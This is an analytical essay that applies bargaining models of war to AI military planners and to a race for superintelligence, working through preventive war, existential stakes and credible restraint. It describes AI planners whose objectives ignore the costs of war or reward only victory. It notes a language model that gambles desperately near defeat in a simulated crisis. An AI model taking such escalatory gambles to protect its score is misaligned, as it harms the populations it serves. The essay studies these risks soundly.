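# Conditions under which rational-restraint arguments fail for AI war planners

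## The case for restraint and what it assumes

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to plan operations as well as to find targets. An AI war planner is an AI system that proposes or chooses military actions to score well on a stated objective, such as holding territory or bringing a rival to terms by a certain date. It may advise people or act itself. The restraint argument, a standard one in international relations, is that war destroys things both sides value, so there should be some settlement that leaves each side better off than fighting would. A planner that compares its options correctly will therefore prefer the settlement. The only motive this argument requires is self-interest, which is much of its appeal when applied to machines, since nobody has to show that the planner is kind. But it also makes assumptions about the stakes, the timing of attack, the opponent and the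 costs that the planner counts. If one of these assumptions fails badly enough, attack becomes the better choice.

### AI planners in late 2026

At present these systems mostly support human decision-makers. The most prominent case is Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran earlier in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a battlefield-management platform built by Palantir. The two systems generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in a video statement carried by Newswav that "humans will always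 make final decisions on what to shoot".

Other systems come closer than target ranking does to deciding whether to fight. DefenseScoop (2025) described Thunderforge, a system for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific that would draft operations plans, run automated wargames of possible courses of action and compare their risks. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* presents COA-GPT, an experimental program meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, called for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The department announced the resulting tools in *DOW Unleashes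 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promising commanders options within seconds and adding that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, promised to keep a human in the loop for nuclear forces in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026).

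So no system in the public record decides whether a state goes to war, though it is unclear how reassuring that is. An officer who picks from a menu is choosing among options the system scored well, and those scores depend on the system's objective and estimates. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer too much to language models because their recommendations are so articulate, complete with coordinates and priorities. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing in Congress where witnesses warned that human approval may not amount to control once AI has shortened the time available to intervene. The January strategy takes the opposite view, directing the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what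 a system pursues and what its owners want.

Autonomous systems are also on the way, at least at the level of the single drone or swarm. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans such a command for its unmanned forces, with an initial capability due by October 1, 2027. The evidence for all this calls for some caution, because most of it comes from the United States and a good deal of it from the Pentagon's own announcements. Kane and Chaudhry also note that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the strategy's main projects, and Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, finds that some early results have fallen short of the hype.

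### Fearon's bargaining model

The standard form of the restraint argument comes from *Rationalist explanations for war*, in which the political scientist James Fearon (1995) tries to explain why wars keep happening even though they are costly. He finds the common explanation, that a state fights when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, incomplete because a war can be worth more to a state than the present situation and still be worth less than a deal the enemy would have accepted. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on the war's eventual result and keep what the fighting consumed. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what stopped them from finding or keeping such a deal.

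In the model, states A and B dispute a prize, such as a piece of territory, with a total value of 1. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight instead, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The costs of fighting are cA for A and cB for B, both as shares of the prize's value.

A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which comes to p − cA. A will therefore accept any share x of at least p − cA. B wins with probability 1 − p, so war is worth 1 − p − cB to B. B accepts a settlement if 1 − x is at least that much, which is the same as saying that x is no more than p + cB. Between these limits lies the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting:

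p − cA < x < p + cB

Its width is cA + cB. Since war costs both sides something, the width is always above zero and the range is never empty. One settlement always lies inside it, namely x = p, a division that simply follows the odds. It gives each side what war would have given it on average, without the bill. (Where p is close to 0 or 1, a limit can fall outside the prize, and the range then stops at nothing or at everything.)

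Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.15. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. Both sides therefore do better than war with any settlement that gives A a share between 0.45 and 0.75.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (expected value) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Settlement at A's limit, x = 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
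| Settlement that follows the odds, x = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Settlement at B's limit, x = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

War would destroy 0.30 of the prize, which is also the width of the bargaining range. The whole dispute is over who gets that 0.30.

The argument predicts that a rational planner avoids war, but the planner may still use threats and seizures. In one version of the model, Fearon lets A impose a new division, after which B can only submit or fight. If A knows B's limit, A does best to take a share of 0.75, the most B will accept without fighting. Avoiding war can also require changing the existing division. If A holds only 0.30 today, A would rather fight than keep that share, and peace depends on B giving up at least another 0.15.

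Fearon defines the cost term cA relative to what a state stands to gain, so it changes with the stakes as well as the casualties. If the prize in the example were worth three times as much and the physical damage stayed the same, each cost would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 and the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65. A settlement would still be possible, but the negotiators would have much less room for error.

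### From starting a war to each step of escalation

Fearon's model concerns the decision to start a war, and it treats the war as a single lottery with a winner and a loser. An AI planner would face many of its decisions later, when fighting has begun and the question is whether to escalate to a more violent or wider conflict. The same reasoning applies if p is A's chance of prevailing after escalation and the costs are the further losses escalation would bring. Losses already suffered don't count, since no choice recovers them. A should then accept any terms for stopping that give it at least p − cA, and B should accept any that give A at most p + cB, so there is again a range of terms that both should accept.

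Suppose A and B are fighting a limited war at sea, and A considers striking ports and power stations on B's mainland. If it did, A would have a 65 percent chance of prevailing, and each side would lose a further 0.25 of the prize's value in the wider war. Both would therefore do better to stop on any terms that gave A between 0.40 and 0.90 of the prize, a larger range than existed before the war began. In a nuclear exchange, the most extreme case, each side would lose more than the whole prize is worth, so both would be better off with any division, even one that gave the other side everything. On this reasoning, the case for restraint gets stronger as the next step gets more destructive.

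This extension of Fearon's result has weaknesses that the original lacks. Small steps bring small losses. A planner that counts the losses from the next strike but leaves out the enemy's reply will greatly underestimate the bargaining range, and it can escalate a long way through steps that each seemed to risk little. Escalation can also be a signal. Fearon points out that saying one is willing to fight conveys little information, because a bluffer would say the same, and that a convincing signal has to be one that a less determined state would hesitate to send. Moves that create a real risk of war, such as mobilizing troops, meet that test. A rational state may therefore take a dangerous step to get better terms, without wanting the war it risks. The restraint argument is stronger against fighting to a finish than against the steps that lead there.

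Besides bargaining theory, repeated dealings between states give a reason to expect restraint, since a state that breaks a truce may suffer the consequences for decades. In the notes to the article, Fearon accepts that reputation can make statements more believable where similar encounters are likely enough to recur, and cites Robert Axelrod's work on tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and betrayal with betrayal. Such motives depend on states expecting to keep dealing with each other, so they are weakest when a planner expects the war to end the rivalry for good. Concern for reputation can also encourage fighting, as when a state fights over something minor to show that it would fight over something important.

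### What the argument needs

Fearon names three assumptions behind the range. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that leaders like a certain half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Leaders who dislike risk make the range wider. Fearon thinks few leaders have violated the second assumption, though Hitler may have. An AI planner's attitude to risk, however, comes from its objective. If the objective scores complete victory as success and every other result as failure, the planner will prefer an even chance of complete victory to a certain half of the prize.

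The third assumption is that the prize can be divided. The Spanish throne, the prize in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War, could not be, or at least nobody proposed that the candidates alternate. Fearon doubts that many issues are indivisible by nature, because states can link one dispute to another or add money to a settlement, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. When leaders cannot find a middle settlement, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle. That seems right for most territorial disputes, but less obviously right for a prize that is valuable only if one side alone holds it.

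Even with all three in place, rational states can end up at war in two ways, according to Fearon. One is that a state has private information and a motive to bluff. Suppose that A in the running example has a secret weapon that raises its real chance of winning to 95 percent, while B still believes it is 60 percent. A now wants at least 0.80 and B will concede at most 0.75, so no deal is acceptable to both. A could reveal the weapon, but that might make it less effective, and B has reason to doubt a mere claim because a weaker A would make the same one. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War. Before it began in 1904, Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Better reasoning alone does not solve this problem for a person or a machine, because the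 other side is hiding the missing facts.

The other way is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. No higher court or police force exists to enforce agreements between states. When applied to an AI war planner, the restraint argument depends mainly on four conditions.

- Bargains will be kept. A share of 0.60 is worth 0.60 only if A expects to go on holding it, which A may not if B is growing stronger and could soon demand more.
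- Attacking first brings little. The model uses the same p whoever moves first, and a large advantage from surprise gives each side a reason to distrust any settlement that leaves the other's forces ready.
- The opponent responds to incentives. B stays at peace because 1 − x is worth more to B than war. An opponent who will attack whatever the consequences has no such limit, and a concession buys nothing from him.
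- Each side's losses count in its objective. The cost cA holds A back only if whoever decides for A counts it. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and sets aside leaders who enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens pay for it, though he considers such cases very important in practice. An AI planner can have the same gap simply because nobody wrote the losses into its objective.

None of these assumptions has to hold perfectly. A modest advantage from surprise or a modest doubt about a promise narrows the range without eliminating it. In the running example the range is 0.30 wide, so the failure of an assumption eliminates it only if the effect is larger than that.

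## Winner-take-all prizes and threats to survival

The prize in an AI rivalry, on some accounts, is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The first state to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats a comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the bargaining model, such large stakes do not by themselves rule out rational restraint, but they make it more fragile, and a threat to survival can defeat it.

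### A larger prize

Tripling the prize narrowed the bargaining range in the running example, and a much larger prize narrows it further. In Fearon's dollar version of the model, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so the range runs from $30 to $70. If the prize is $10,000 and fighting still costs each player $20, fighting is worth $4,980 on average, and the range runs from $4,980 to $5,020. The range is still $40 wide, but it has shrunk from 40 percent of the prize to 0.4 percent, and no prize is large enough to close it completely.

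Even modest overoptimism can eliminate such a narrow range. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, the range disappears once the excess is larger than their combined costs as a share of the prize. With $100 at stake, the excess can reach 40 percentage points before a deal becomes impossible, but with $10,000 at stake, half a point is too much. AI makes such disagreements more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as they would planes or missiles, and that existing measures of it are often wrong, so two governments could easily differ about who is ahead.

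However, a larger prize would probably also make a war more destructive, because states fight harder when more is at stake. A war between nuclear powers over lasting dominance, for example, would probably do far more damage than a war over a border province.

### A prize that cannot be divided

A lead in superintelligence might be worth having only if nobody else has one. Suppose that the prize in the running example has to go whole to either A or B. War is worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, so each would rather fight than get nothing. Both would prefer a split that gave A between 0.45 and 0.75 of the prize, but the prize can't be split. Fearon accepts this as a coherent, if rare, reason for war. He suggests side payments or random allocation as ways around the problem, and mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

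Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), builds on that suggestion to argue that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery. In Powell's example, A has a 60 percent chance of winning the prize and B has a 40 percent chance, but fighting destroys part of its value. Drawing lots with the same odds would raise A's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.60 and B's from 0.25 to 0.40. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties save money by going to binding arbitration as long as their chances there are about the same as in court.

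The reply also covers a planner that would rather gamble than take a certain half of the prize, since it should have no objection to a lottery with the same odds as war. But it will prefer the lottery to war only if it counts the damage war does. If it values only victory, it will rate the lottery and war equally.

If A loses the draw, it gets nothing, but war is still worth 0.45 to it, so it would gain by refusing the result. The same is true of B if it loses. Each side can foresee this and has little reason to trust the other to accept a loss. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is a commitment problem, which leaves two rational explanations for war, hidden information and unenforceable promises, instead of Fearon's three.

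The obstacle is larger for superintelligence because the prize is itself a source of power. The loser would have to end its own program permanently, and a winner that had promised compensation might soon be strong enough to withhold it. Powell attributes several kinds of bargaining breakdown to large, rapid shifts in power like this one. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let states make binding commitments, which would aid both cooperation and coercion. Lotteries and shared prizes would then be much more practical, but nobody has yet shown how such commitments would work between rival governments.

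Repeated dealings make up for the lack of enforcement better when they are more likely to continue. Suppose that after breaking an agreement, the offender loses h in every later round of the rivalry, and that each round has a probability d of being followed by another. The expected punishment is then h × d/(1 − d). At d = 0.9 this is 9h, which would deter most cheating. At d = 0.5 it is only h, and at d = 0 it is nothing, however large h is. For a state that expects the coming war to destroy its rival, or to leave it safe from retaliation by anyone, d is close to 0. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes this about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In that paper, the winner dominates so completely that the loser has no credible second strike. If the winner would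 lead only one rival, other states could still punish it.

### When survival is at stake

The standard model implies that if both sides know the facts, a satisfied state should always concede whatever it takes to satisfy a dissatisfied one. Powell thinks this gives a strange account of 1939, when Britain went to war after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. Some demands are hard to treat as a share of a prize, because the state that grants them may not survive to enjoy the rest.

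The choice then looks different. Let L be the loss from annihilation, r the chance of annihilation if the planner waits, and C the ordinary cost of a war, meaning the deaths and damage that the state would live through. Let p now stand for the chance of surviving a war, which for a state that would perish in defeat is the same as its chance of winning. Waiting has an expected loss of r × L. War has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L + C. The planner does better to attack when the first is larger than the second, and dividing both by L gives the condition:

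r > (1 − p) + C/L

If p is 0.7, war brings a 30 percent chance of annihilation. The table shows the choice at two levels of risk from waiting.

| Loss from annihilation (L) | Attack if r is above | Choice at r = 0.20 | Choice at r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times C | 0.50 | Wait | Wait |
| 10 times C | 0.40 | Wait | Wait |
| 50 times C | 0.32 | Wait | Attack |
| 1,000 times C | 0.301 | Wait | Attack |

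As L grows, C/L shrinks toward zero and only the two survival chances matter. Costs short of annihilation, which discourage war in Fearon's model, lose their influence, and a planner could accept millions of deaths to raise the chance of survival by a few percentage points. The claim that high stakes defeat restraint is right about this, but a larger L does not itself favor attack, because L counts against both attacking and waiting. At r = 0.20 the planner should wait, however terrible annihilation would be.

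When war threatens survival more than waiting does, existential stakes strengthen the case for restraint. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, recall that during the Cold War either superpower could expect a second strike to destroy it if it attacked the other. If an attack leaves a 10 percent chance of survival, the planner should wait unless waiting carries more than a 90 percent risk of annihilation.

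Tan's model gives the same contrast. Two states race to deploy AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D. The catastrophe would hit both states whoever deployed, so the term −(1 − π)D appears in both the leader's and the follower's payoffs and cancels when they are compared. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than coming second whenever V exceeds I/π. With I = 10 and π = 0.5, this threshold is 20, whether D is 100 or a million. In a nuclear standoff, however, the state that waits survives, so D counts only against attacking. If π is now the chance that a first strike succeeds, the same values of I and π give a threshold of 120 when D is 100 and 1,020 when D is 1,000.

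D cancels only if the rival would deploy anyway, at the same risk. If both could hold off, neither would suffer the catastrophe and D would matter again. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who modeled the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Sharing the prize also favors restraint in Tan's own model, provided the leader actually hands over the follower's share. If that share is S, the threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π), which rises from 20 at S = 0 to 100 at S = 0.4 and grows without limit as S approaches one half.

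In a confrontation over AI, much depends on what r measures. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Disempowerment here includes both the Communist Party losing power and China ceasing to be a great power. Either would be an enormous loss to China's leaders, but most of the population would survive it. Suppose a planner considers domination half as bad as nuclear destruction. If it had a 70 percent chance of surviving a war, it should attack only if the chance of domination were above 60 percent. If it had only a 40 percent chance of surviving, it should wait even if domination were certain. An AI planner would miss this difference if its objective counted the fall of the government and the destruction of the country as the same failure.

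The comparison also assumes that surviving the war removes the threat. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could be sure of eliminating a rival's AI program, by cyberattack or otherwise. If a 10 percent risk of annihilation remained after a successful war, the threshold in the example would rise from 0.30 to 0.37, and a planner facing a risk of 0.35 should wait. The planner also has options besides attacking and simply waiting. The rival would suffer in a war too, so it has reason to bring r below 0.30 by allowing inspections or slowing its program, provided the planner can rely on these measures to last.

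Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, states would rationally see a rival's program as an existential threat that justified military action. On the same assumption, losing control of one's own superintelligence would also be an existential threat, so Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to race. They make a convincing case that states share an interest in such an agreement, but it would have to survive each side's suspicion that the other is cheating. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless could feel an overwhelming need to strike, even on incomplete information. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues nearly the opposite,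 that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war and that there is no obvious threshold at which to start one. The second view seems the better guide for a careful planner, since few intelligence services could tell a risk of 0.20 from one of 0.35, though Brundage may still be right about what a frightened government would do.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war then at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Leaving the missiles in Cuba seems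 very unlikely to have carried a comparable risk of American annihilation. Kennedy also chose a naval blockade over an attack, so the crisis is better evidence that leaders will take dangerous steps to get better terms than that they will start wars to survive.

### Gambling from a losing position

A side that already expects ruin has little to lose by attacking. If r is 0.95 and C is negligible compared with L, attacking is the better choice when it offers more than a 5 percent chance of survival.

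Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection and have studied it mostly in leaders who face removal from office. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) starts from the fact that citizens usually cannot tell whether a war was a sensible decision when it began, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end.

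Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, get a similar result without hidden information. Suppose a leader needs a war result of about 0.5 to keep enough supporters, and the war is heading for 0.3. Accepting 0.3 means almost certain removal. A gamble with even chances of 0 and 0.6 has the same average but gives the leader roughly an even chance of staying in power. A leader heading for 0.7 would refuse a gamble of that size, because it could only lower the chance of staying in power.

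Goemans and Fey illustrate this mechanism with Germany in January 1917. German leaders no longer expected to win, and they feared that a peace without gains to reward the working class would bring down the monarchy. On January 9 they decided on unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders knew of the submarine threat but still offered terms that they expected Germany to refuse. They were confident of victory and could reward their own workers with the vote. One case cannot show how common the mechanism is, but it suggests that a state on the winning side can provoke a desperate gamble by offering terms that the enemy's leaders could not survive.

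States as a whole can be in a similar position, though the theory was not designed for them. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) told the conference on September 6 that Japan's oil and other war materials were running down daily, and its defensive strength with them. He was assuming that diplomacy had failed, in which case waiting meant a slow defeat. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor three months later.

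A closer parallel to an AI planner may be the subordinate general in *Rulers and Generals*, a model of command in wartime. A ruler who already thinks a general incompetent will dismiss him if he refuses to attack, so the general takes gambles that can end in decisive defeat. An AI planner's objective can create the same incentive, even though the planner has no career to protect. It might get full marks for holding a province on a certain date and none for anything less. When such a planner is about to fail, like a language model facing defeat at a deadline in a simulated crisis, it can try something desperate without lowering its score, even though its state could lose a great deal.

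## Fear of a rival's coming advantage

A state that is still strong can also have a reason to attack if it expects to be much weaker than its rival in a few years. A war begun for this reason is preventive, whereas a pre-emptive war answers an attack that the state expects soon. Fearon traces preventive war to a commitment problem. The rising state would promise its rival a generous share for years to come, since it would lose less that way than by fighting, but once it has grown stronger it will have little reason to keep the promise.

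### A two-period example

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. A is the declining side. It would win a war today with probability p1 and a war tomorrow with the lower probability p2. A war today settles who gets the prize in both periods. A war on either day reduces each side's total payoff by c.

If A attacks today, it expects 2·p1 − c. If it waits, the most that B can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. Tomorrow B is stronger and makes the demands, as the rising state does in Fearon's version. B will then leave A just enough to keep it from fighting, which is p2 − c, or nothing if p2 − c is below zero. So A fights, even when B offers the whole prize today, if

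2·p1 − c > 1 + max(p2 − c, 0)

Suppose A and a rising rival, B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. A would win a war today with probability p1 = 0.8 but a war tomorrow with probability only p2 = 0.3, and A loses c = 0.2 by fighting in either period. War today is worth 2(0.8) − 0.2 = 1.4 to A. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, because B can give A no more than the whole prize today and A can expect only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from fighting tomorrow. A therefore attacks. If c is 0.7 instead, war today is worth only 0.9. A could not credibly threaten to fight tomorrow and would get nothing then, but waiting is still worth 1 if B gives up the whole prize today, so A keeps the peace.

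In the first case, both sides would do better than war if A kept 0.75 of the prize in each period. A would get 1.5 instead of the 1.4 it expects from war, and B would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But tomorrow B could take 0.9 of the prize without a fight, so A has no reason to believe a promise by B to settle for 0.25.

An equivalent form of the condition is 2·p1 − 1 > max(p2, c). If p1 is 0.8, A attacks when its chance of winning tomorrow (p2) and the cost of war (c) are both below 0.6.

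| A's chance tomorrow (p2) | Cost of war (c) | War today | Most from waiting | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.10 | War |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.00 | War |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Wait |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.45 | Wait |

As long as c is smaller than p2, it does not affect A's choice. Higher losses from war make attacking today less attractive, but they also weaken A's threat to fight tomorrow, which reduces the share B will leave A. A planner can therefore count every loss in full and still prefer war.

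With only two periods, A needs better than an even chance of winning today before it will attack. But suppose a war today would settle ten periods, and A expects no chance of winning after the first. Fighting is then worth 10·p1 − c, and waiting is worth 1. If c is 0.2, A should fight whenever its chance of winning today is above 12 percent. If c is 5, which is half of everything at stake, it needs more than 60 percent. The time horizon in an AI planner's objective can therefore decide whether it attacks. If c is 0.2 and the planner has an even chance of winning today but none later, it would wait if scored on two periods and attack if scored on ten.

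### Large and rapid shifts of power

Powell generalizes this result. War follows if, from one period to the next, the amount the rising side can win by fighting grows by more than a war would destroy. The rising side can hand over the whole prize today, but it cannot credibly promise that it will later accept less than it could win by force.

In Powell's version of preventive war, fighting permanently destroys a fraction k of the prize. If the states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining side fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than k/(1 − k). The fall must exceed 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of the prize, and 43 points if it destroys 30 percent. If war destroys half the prize or more, no fall is large enough.

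Powell's test is harder to meet than the two-period formula, in which B makes all the demands tomorrow. B would also lose 0.2 in a war tomorrow, so it would give A up to 0.5 to avoid one. If A could get the full 0.5, waiting would be worth 1.5 and A would not attack. If p2 were 0.1, however, A could get at most 1.3 by waiting, and it would attack no matter which side made the demands.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 in one step is twice the 25-point threshold. Five steps of 10 points each stay below it, which leaves room for a peaceful bargain at every step but doesn't guarantee one. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain in *The Armed Peace* that the shift can lead to war only if it happens before the two sides can negotiate. If they can adjust as it happens, the rising side can extract a series of small concessions without having to fight.

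Leventoğlu and Slantchev also ask how fighting would solve the problem. Of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended short of total military victory, so the loser often survived and could grow strong again. Suppose, in the two-period example, that a war today might fail to stop B's rise, and that B would then reopen the division tomorrow and leave A with 0.1. A should attack only if the war has more than a 57 percent chance of stopping the rise. A planner considering bombing a rival's AI program would therefore need to estimate how soon the rival could rebuild.

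### Preventive motives in past crises

In the example, A and B agree on who would win a war today and who would win one tomorrow, and each understands what the other wants. The example does not depend on a mistake or on bad intentions. Fearon also argues that the declining state has more to fear from the peace it will have to accept than from a later attack. He illustrates this with the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of oil would have given it great bargaining power.

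In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation there, but Austria could not have enforced the promise later. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The fear probably made them more willing to risk war.

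Powell describes a related motive for war, the cost of keeping up with a rival. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to pay for a superior nuclear force indefinitely, the burden could drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting a war at the best moment. The United States never started one, though it expected its nuclear lead to shrink. A long and expensive AI race could similarly tempt a state to attack, even if it and its rival stayed equally strong.

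One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. The AI equivalent would presumably be to share chips or models. A government racing to get ahead would find that hard to accept, but sharing would work better than a promise because it changes p2 itself.

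### Why a race for superintelligence could invite attack

If superintelligence is as decisive as *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, p2 is close to zero and stays there. A rival might respond with a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States, which also wants to avoid nuclear war, would not retaliate in full. Such an attack seems attractive because the attacker expects a low c. If the United States did retaliate in full, c could be larger than anything the attacker hoped to save.

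The paper describes three situations in which a race would not create a serious risk of war. First, the rival might not realize what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing either, and the leader would have no reason to race against it. Second, the leader might keep its progress secret, which seems unlikely when rivals can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Third, the rival might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race, but that requires a race so close that neither side could spare much time for safety. A rival that can steal the leader's work through espionage also has less need to attack, but the leader then loses the advantage it was racing for.

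As evidence, the paper cites a wargame by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. The result is suggestive at best, because players generally accept a game's premise about what the technology can do, and real governments might not.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, OscarD (2025) applies Fearon's two explanations to the same race and finds the commitment problem more serious. Other states might be content to live with a state with superintelligence that shared its wealth and left them alone, if they could be sure it would.

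*The Manhattan Trap* argues for an agreement not to race on the grounds that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends this work with a model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. A trust dilemma may describe an agreement not to build something that both states consider dangerous to its owner. It is much less likely to describe a situation in which one state already controls superintelligence and has only promised to use it gently.

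### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. Restraint here means not threatening the survival of its rivals, even if AI made doing so easy. They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to bind a future United States that is far stronger than the present one. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. New leaders come to power, and the present ones may become more aggressive as domination becomes feasible. Fearon's argument works even if intentions never change, so the type-shift problem gives rivals an additional reason to doubt the promise.

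These obstacles defeat many of the usual ways states show good faith. For example, a state can accept a loss that a state with bad intentions would refuse, but this fails if the loss is the same whatever the state does later. An aggressive state will accept such a loss too, because it wants to avoid a preventive war at least as much as a peaceful state does, since it expects to gain more from surviving until it is dominant. Patell and Guest find that spreading the loss over time doesn't help.

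A better signal would harm the state only if it broke its word. A public promise works this way if voters and other governments would punish the state for breaking it. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. But voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy, and other governments might no longer be able to punish it. The state would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it may prefer a good reputation to ruling by force, but Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough.

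The penalty for attacking can also be material. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest see several difficulties with this kind of escrow. The amount would have to be large enough to matter to the United States once it is much richer, yet small enough for Congress to accept today. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

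### Removing the option to attack

Stronger guarantees would make domination impossible rather than just difficult. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with it or lack the necessary abilities. But nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and developers would also have to convince rivals that they had no secret system without the safeguard. A system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

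Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering the adversary's airspace. This limit requires only that the missile track its location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack is harder to build, because it has to detect an attack while both sides have reasons to deceive it. These limits would also have to cover most of the arsenal, or the remaining weapons would be enough for an attack.

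Another proposal is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centers if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent, since a complaint of serious violation brought back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could trigger the switch, but adding a way to override it would weaken the guarantee.

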